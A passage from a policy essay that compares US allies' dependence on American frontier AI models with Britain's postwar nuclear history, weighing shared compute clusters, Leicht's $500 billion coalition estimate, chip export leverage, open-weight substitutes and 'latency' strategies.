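Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants the United States to avoid the problem by including its allies from the start. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he proposes that the United States, allied governments and leading companies jointly pay for a very large computing cluster and train frontier models on it. He bases the plan on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the costs and receive access in tiers. The cluster would be in the United States, under American security, and Washington would probably make the final decisions after consulting the others. Users in member countries could send requests to the finished model, or licensed organizations could hold copies under supervision. Belfield compares the second arrangement to a central enrichment plant that supplies fuel to power stations elsewhere.

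The plan resembles the one American officials offered Britain in 1949, with production in North America and a share of the product for allies. Belfield thinks today's allies could insist on good terms because they could threaten to build a rival, combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. They could also slow an American project by withholding these resources.

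He has doubts about the threat himself. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, and he doubts that they could replace it or that Britain or France would provide it instead. He calls the rival project very much a second-best. He ranks even the American-led version below a private project and a purely national one for feasibility, though he ranks it first on five of his other six criteria, including safety and legitimacy.

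Belfield uses the Manhattan Project as a warning, writing that Britain and Canada mainly contributed research and scientists and had no part in decisions. This overlooks the rights that Britain won at Quebec and lost after the war. The allies in Belfield's project would face the same danger. They could leave if Washington ignored them, but the cluster they had helped pay for would stay in America.

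### Leicht's $500 billion estimate

A few days after the June order, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that a coalition would need about $500 billion over four years for a rival project to reach the frontier.

| Expense | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
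| Staff, including researchers hired from American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the allies' existing AI industry | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centers are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| American coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that his chip and data center figures might be off by a lot. Still, his total shows how far earlier national projects were from the frontier. Singapore's family of language models, which Chavez (2024) describes in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, had a budget of about $52 million, roughly one ten-thousandth of Leicht's total.

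Leicht expects the most likely members of the coalition to be the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but he doubts they would reliably join, because Washington could offer each of them a separate deal. Washington could also refuse to sell chips to the coalition. Leicht concludes that governments will not do any of this. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026), he said that the countries could afford the venture together, but that probably no treasury would happily pay its share of something so speculative. He would rather see allies make themselves useful to the American AI industry by supplying components, manufacturing and data centers in return for access.

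Leicht also dismisses the cheaper option of a model that stays a few months behind the best. He argues that if Washington keeps the best models to itself, a second-best model will not protect anyone, and if Washington shares them, importing American models is cheaper. But this argument overlooks temporary cutoffs such as the June controls, which lasted 18 days. A slightly older model would have been useful to a hospital or a power company during that time.

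### Managed dependence and pooled leverage

Leicht favors a form of managed dependence. In February 2026, Leicht and Ball argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers (significant states other than the United States and China) could compete and even lead in using frontier AI. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) calls complete self-reliance in AI an illusion. Researchers at Chatham House recommend "informed dependence," in which a country puts the terms in writing and monitors the risks. They acknowledge that this is still a bet on one superpower's long-term willingness to provide access.

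Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that dependent countries would receive different versions of the same American models, and that close allies such as Britain, Japan and Australia would bargain for better versions, shorter delays and guarantees against sudden withdrawal. The prediction is plausible, because Britain has accepted something similar for its missiles since 1962. But Britain secured its terms in a formal agreement and makes its own warheads. No ally had a comparable agreement on AI models when the June order arrived.

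Guy Ward-Jackson, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, suggests in *The Future's Not Set* that allies pool the parts of the AI supply chain they control and bargain together for access to American models before trying Leicht's more expensive project. The United States might still draw members away one by one, but it could do that to Leicht's coalition too, and failed bargaining would not cost $500 billion. If the bargaining failed for other reasons, the same coalition could still build a model.

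Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* goes further, recommending that allies insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and be willing to turn to China if Washington refuses. The threat might be useful, but carrying it out would probably be a mistake. As the Chicago Policy Review article notes, allies would exchange their dependence on the United States for a deeper dependence on China that they would find harder to contest.

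### The security case for exclusivity

Exclusivity may be justified if a leak would do more harm than offending allies. The Chicago Policy Review article argues that the same model can speed up research, find software flaws and help plan military operations, and that a rival that gets access can copy some of its abilities. It therefore recommends that the United States sell most AI widely but keep the best systems where it can withdraw them. According to Axios, the White House judges its partners more bluntly, by how much they can help America win the AI race.

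Belfield takes seriously the objection that more partners would mean more chances for espionage, and he cites Klaus Fuchs as an example. But he also noted in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop organized criminals or its own insiders, so excluding allies would leave the main weakness in place. Fuchs likewise took his most valuable secrets from an American laboratory.

Exclusivity also protects only abilities that others lack. The June order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cody (2026) reports in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though an earlier version of Mythos succeeded more often. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Security is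 therefore a much better reason to restrict a model like Mythos than one like Fable, and it becomes a weaker reason as competitors catch up. American atomic secrecy lost much of its value in the same way after the Soviet test of 1949.

### What critics say about nuclear analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI, unlike a bomb, has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions can respond. No event has yet produced agreement about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb.

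Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, offers cautionary examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even a nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI is instructive. Hatz sorts the works into four groups, none of which is about how excluded allies react, so that question has had less attention than arms races or international inspection.

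Sofi objects more specifically that selective sharing worked in the Cold War because American spending on defense research dwarfed that of the allies combined and technologies took decades to develop. Sofi thinks neither is true today. The point about development time is convincing, but the point about spending is less so for frontier AI, since Sofi also puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at 74 percent.

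### Know-how and finished products

The McMahon Act withheld knowledge that British engineers could work out for themselves in a few years. The June order took away the use of a finished product, and engineers in London could not have restored it that evening, whatever they knew. The cancellation of Skybolt is a closer parallel than the Act because Britain was relying on a product that the Americans could decide not to supply.

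Users of a hosted model are even more exposed than Britain is with Trident. A missile already aboard a submarine stays there if Washington ends cooperation, but the company that runs a model can change it or switch it off at any moment. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise Britain to run frontier AI on its own soil instead of trying to build a British model. Holding a copy would give an ally independence of decision for as long as the copy remained useful, but not independence of supply, because the ally would still need America for the next version.

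Know-how may be easier to obtain than it was in 1946. Leicht wants to hire researchers from American companies, who would bring much of their knowledge with them, and calls this a somewhat legal form of industrial espionage. Penney's team also worked largely from memory. But Leicht expects the opportunity to shrink as companies divide up their work and AI agents do more of it.

### The cost as a share of national output

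Britain's atomic program cost roughly £15 million a year between 1946 and 1953, when national output averaged about £13 billion. Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year. The table shows each annual cost as a share of approximate national output, using 2026 values for the AI project.

| Program | Cost per year | Output per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| British atomic program, 1946–1953 | £15 million | £13 billion | 0.1% |
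| AI project, Britain alone | $125 billion | $4 trillion | 3% |
| AI project, European Union alone | $125 billion | $22 trillion | 0.6% |
| AI project, EU, Canada and Australia | $125 billion | $26 trillion | 0.5% |

If Britain acted alone, the AI project would be 25 to 30 times as heavy a burden as the bomb was. It would cost more than Britain's entire defense budget, whereas the atomic program cost about a fortieth of the 1948 defense budget. The European Union's burden would be about five times Britain's postwar one, which is heavy but not impossible. If Britain spent the same share of its output on AI as it did on the bomb, it would have $4 billion to $5 billion a year. Leicht notes that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster.

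The comparison is rough. The British figure leaves out the bombers, the hydrogen bomb, and what Britain learned at American expense during the war. Leicht's figure includes $80 billion for managing political opposition, and a successful AI company, unlike a bomb, could earn some of the money back. But even if he has overestimated the cost by half, Britain could not repeat alone what it did in the 1940s.

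Britain and France could each respond to exclusion with a national program because each could afford one alone. With AI, a coalition would have to make that decision, and the nuclear record on coalitions is poor. The French, German and Italian project of 1958 lasted only months. Leicht wants coalition members to commit most of their money and equipment irreversibly. That might have saved the 1958 project, but it would also make governments slower to join.

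### How fast a latecomer falls behind

In 1958, Britain was three or four years behind in hydrogen bombs, which was good enough because an older bomb could still destroy a city and Britain's progress qualified it for American help. A frontier model loses its advantage much sooner. Leicht expects the coalition's first model to help for about three months, after which the coalition would have to pay for the next one.

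A latecomer may also fall further behind while it builds. AI agents already do much of the work in the leading companies, and an outsider would start with worse ones. Leicht told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. In the same interview, he conceded that a short lead may not matter everywhere. If a factory needs two years to start making a new material, discovering it a few months earlier gives little advantage.

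Building an inferior version first, as Britain did to regain American confidence, is therefore less promising for AI. It would work only if Washington thought a slightly older allied model was worth having or worth preventing. Starting early would still help, as it did for Attlee's ministers, whose early start on reactors had given them something to bargain over by 1949.

### American chips and open models

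Britain and France could do without American fissile material because they had uranium and could build reactors. A coalition building a frontier model would need about 3 million chips of a kind designed by Nvidia, an American company. Leicht thinks Washington would be very unlikely to keep allowing their export to a successful rival. The American computer embargo did little to slow French bomb designers, for whom computers were only an aid. For a frontier model, computing power is closer to an essential material, as plutonium was for a bomb. The nuclear lesson that material is easier to withhold than knowledge therefore applies more strongly to AI. This suggests that the United States could stop an allied AI program more easily than it could have stopped Britain's nuclear program.

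Models themselves are harder to contain. A trained model is a file, as Cody points out, and some developers publish open-weight models that anyone can download and run. An excluded ally can therefore get a weaker substitute almost at once, which reduces the pressure to build a rival. Nuclear history has no equivalent, since no government released a working bomb for others to copy.

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, base a policy on this. They borrow the idea of nuclear latency, the position of a country such as Japan that has no bomb but has the plutonium and industry to make one fairly quickly. Under their AI version, European governments would share data and computing power, practice switching between suppliers, and keep a permanent staff able to adapt open-weight models. They would also agree in advance on what kind of cutoff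 would trigger a larger effort.

This is probably the most practical of the proposals for a single country or a small group, but the substitute is less independent than it looks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it asked allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply and the substitute. Canada was content to be able to build a bomb without building one, but it trusted the United States to defend it. Latency may be enough for an ally that expects cutoffs to be short and rare, but too little for one that has stopped trusting Washington.

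### Private companies

The American government owned the wartime nuclear plants, and no company lost a large export market when Congress passed the McMahon Act. Anthropic was worth $965 billion when the June order arrived, according to Reuters' *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable*, and American AI companies depend on foreign customers for part of their growth. Allies therefore have American business interests on their side, which Attlee did not. Leicht hopes Nvidia, which wants many buyers, would argue for letting a coalition buy its chips.

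Private ownership also creates its own form of dependence. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, prefer a comparison with oil. In the twentieth century, foreign companies obtained exclusive rights to Middle Eastern oil through concessions that weakened the host governments' control of their own territory. Companies now sell "sovereign" data centers and models, and the paper warns that these companies may decide what sovereignty means. Yew and colleagues admit that the parallel is imperfect, because AI companies sell a resource to the host countries rather than taking one from them.

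The wartime agreements are more directly instructive, because Roosevelt's promise to Churchill did not bind Congress, just as a contract with an AI company does not bind the Commerce Department. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees with one another for this reason. A treaty would be safer than an executive understanding, though much harder to get.

### What the allies hold

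In 1947 Britain had uranium that American plants badly needed. Today's allies control more of what the United States needs for AI. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of controlled nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies at many steps in the supply of AI chips. Several of these companies are in allied countries. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and South Korea supplies much of their memory.

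Allies have so far gained little from hosting key suppliers. Ward-Jackson finds that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in earlier talks on export controls, because the United States could also press the Dutch on defense, finance and trade. Britain was in a similar position in 1947, when Vandenberg wanted to tie American economic aid to Britain's uranium. Allies may also lose this leverage, because the more America depends on a foreign supplier, the more it wants to make the product at home.

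Pooling would make it harder for Washington to press one ally at a time, but the allies would still have to decide what to ask for. In the modus vivendi of 1948, Britain traded its uranium for an exchange of information that American officials could narrow whenever they liked. Allies would make much the same bargain if they traded chipmaking equipment for access to the current model, without a right to its successors or to notice before a cutoff.
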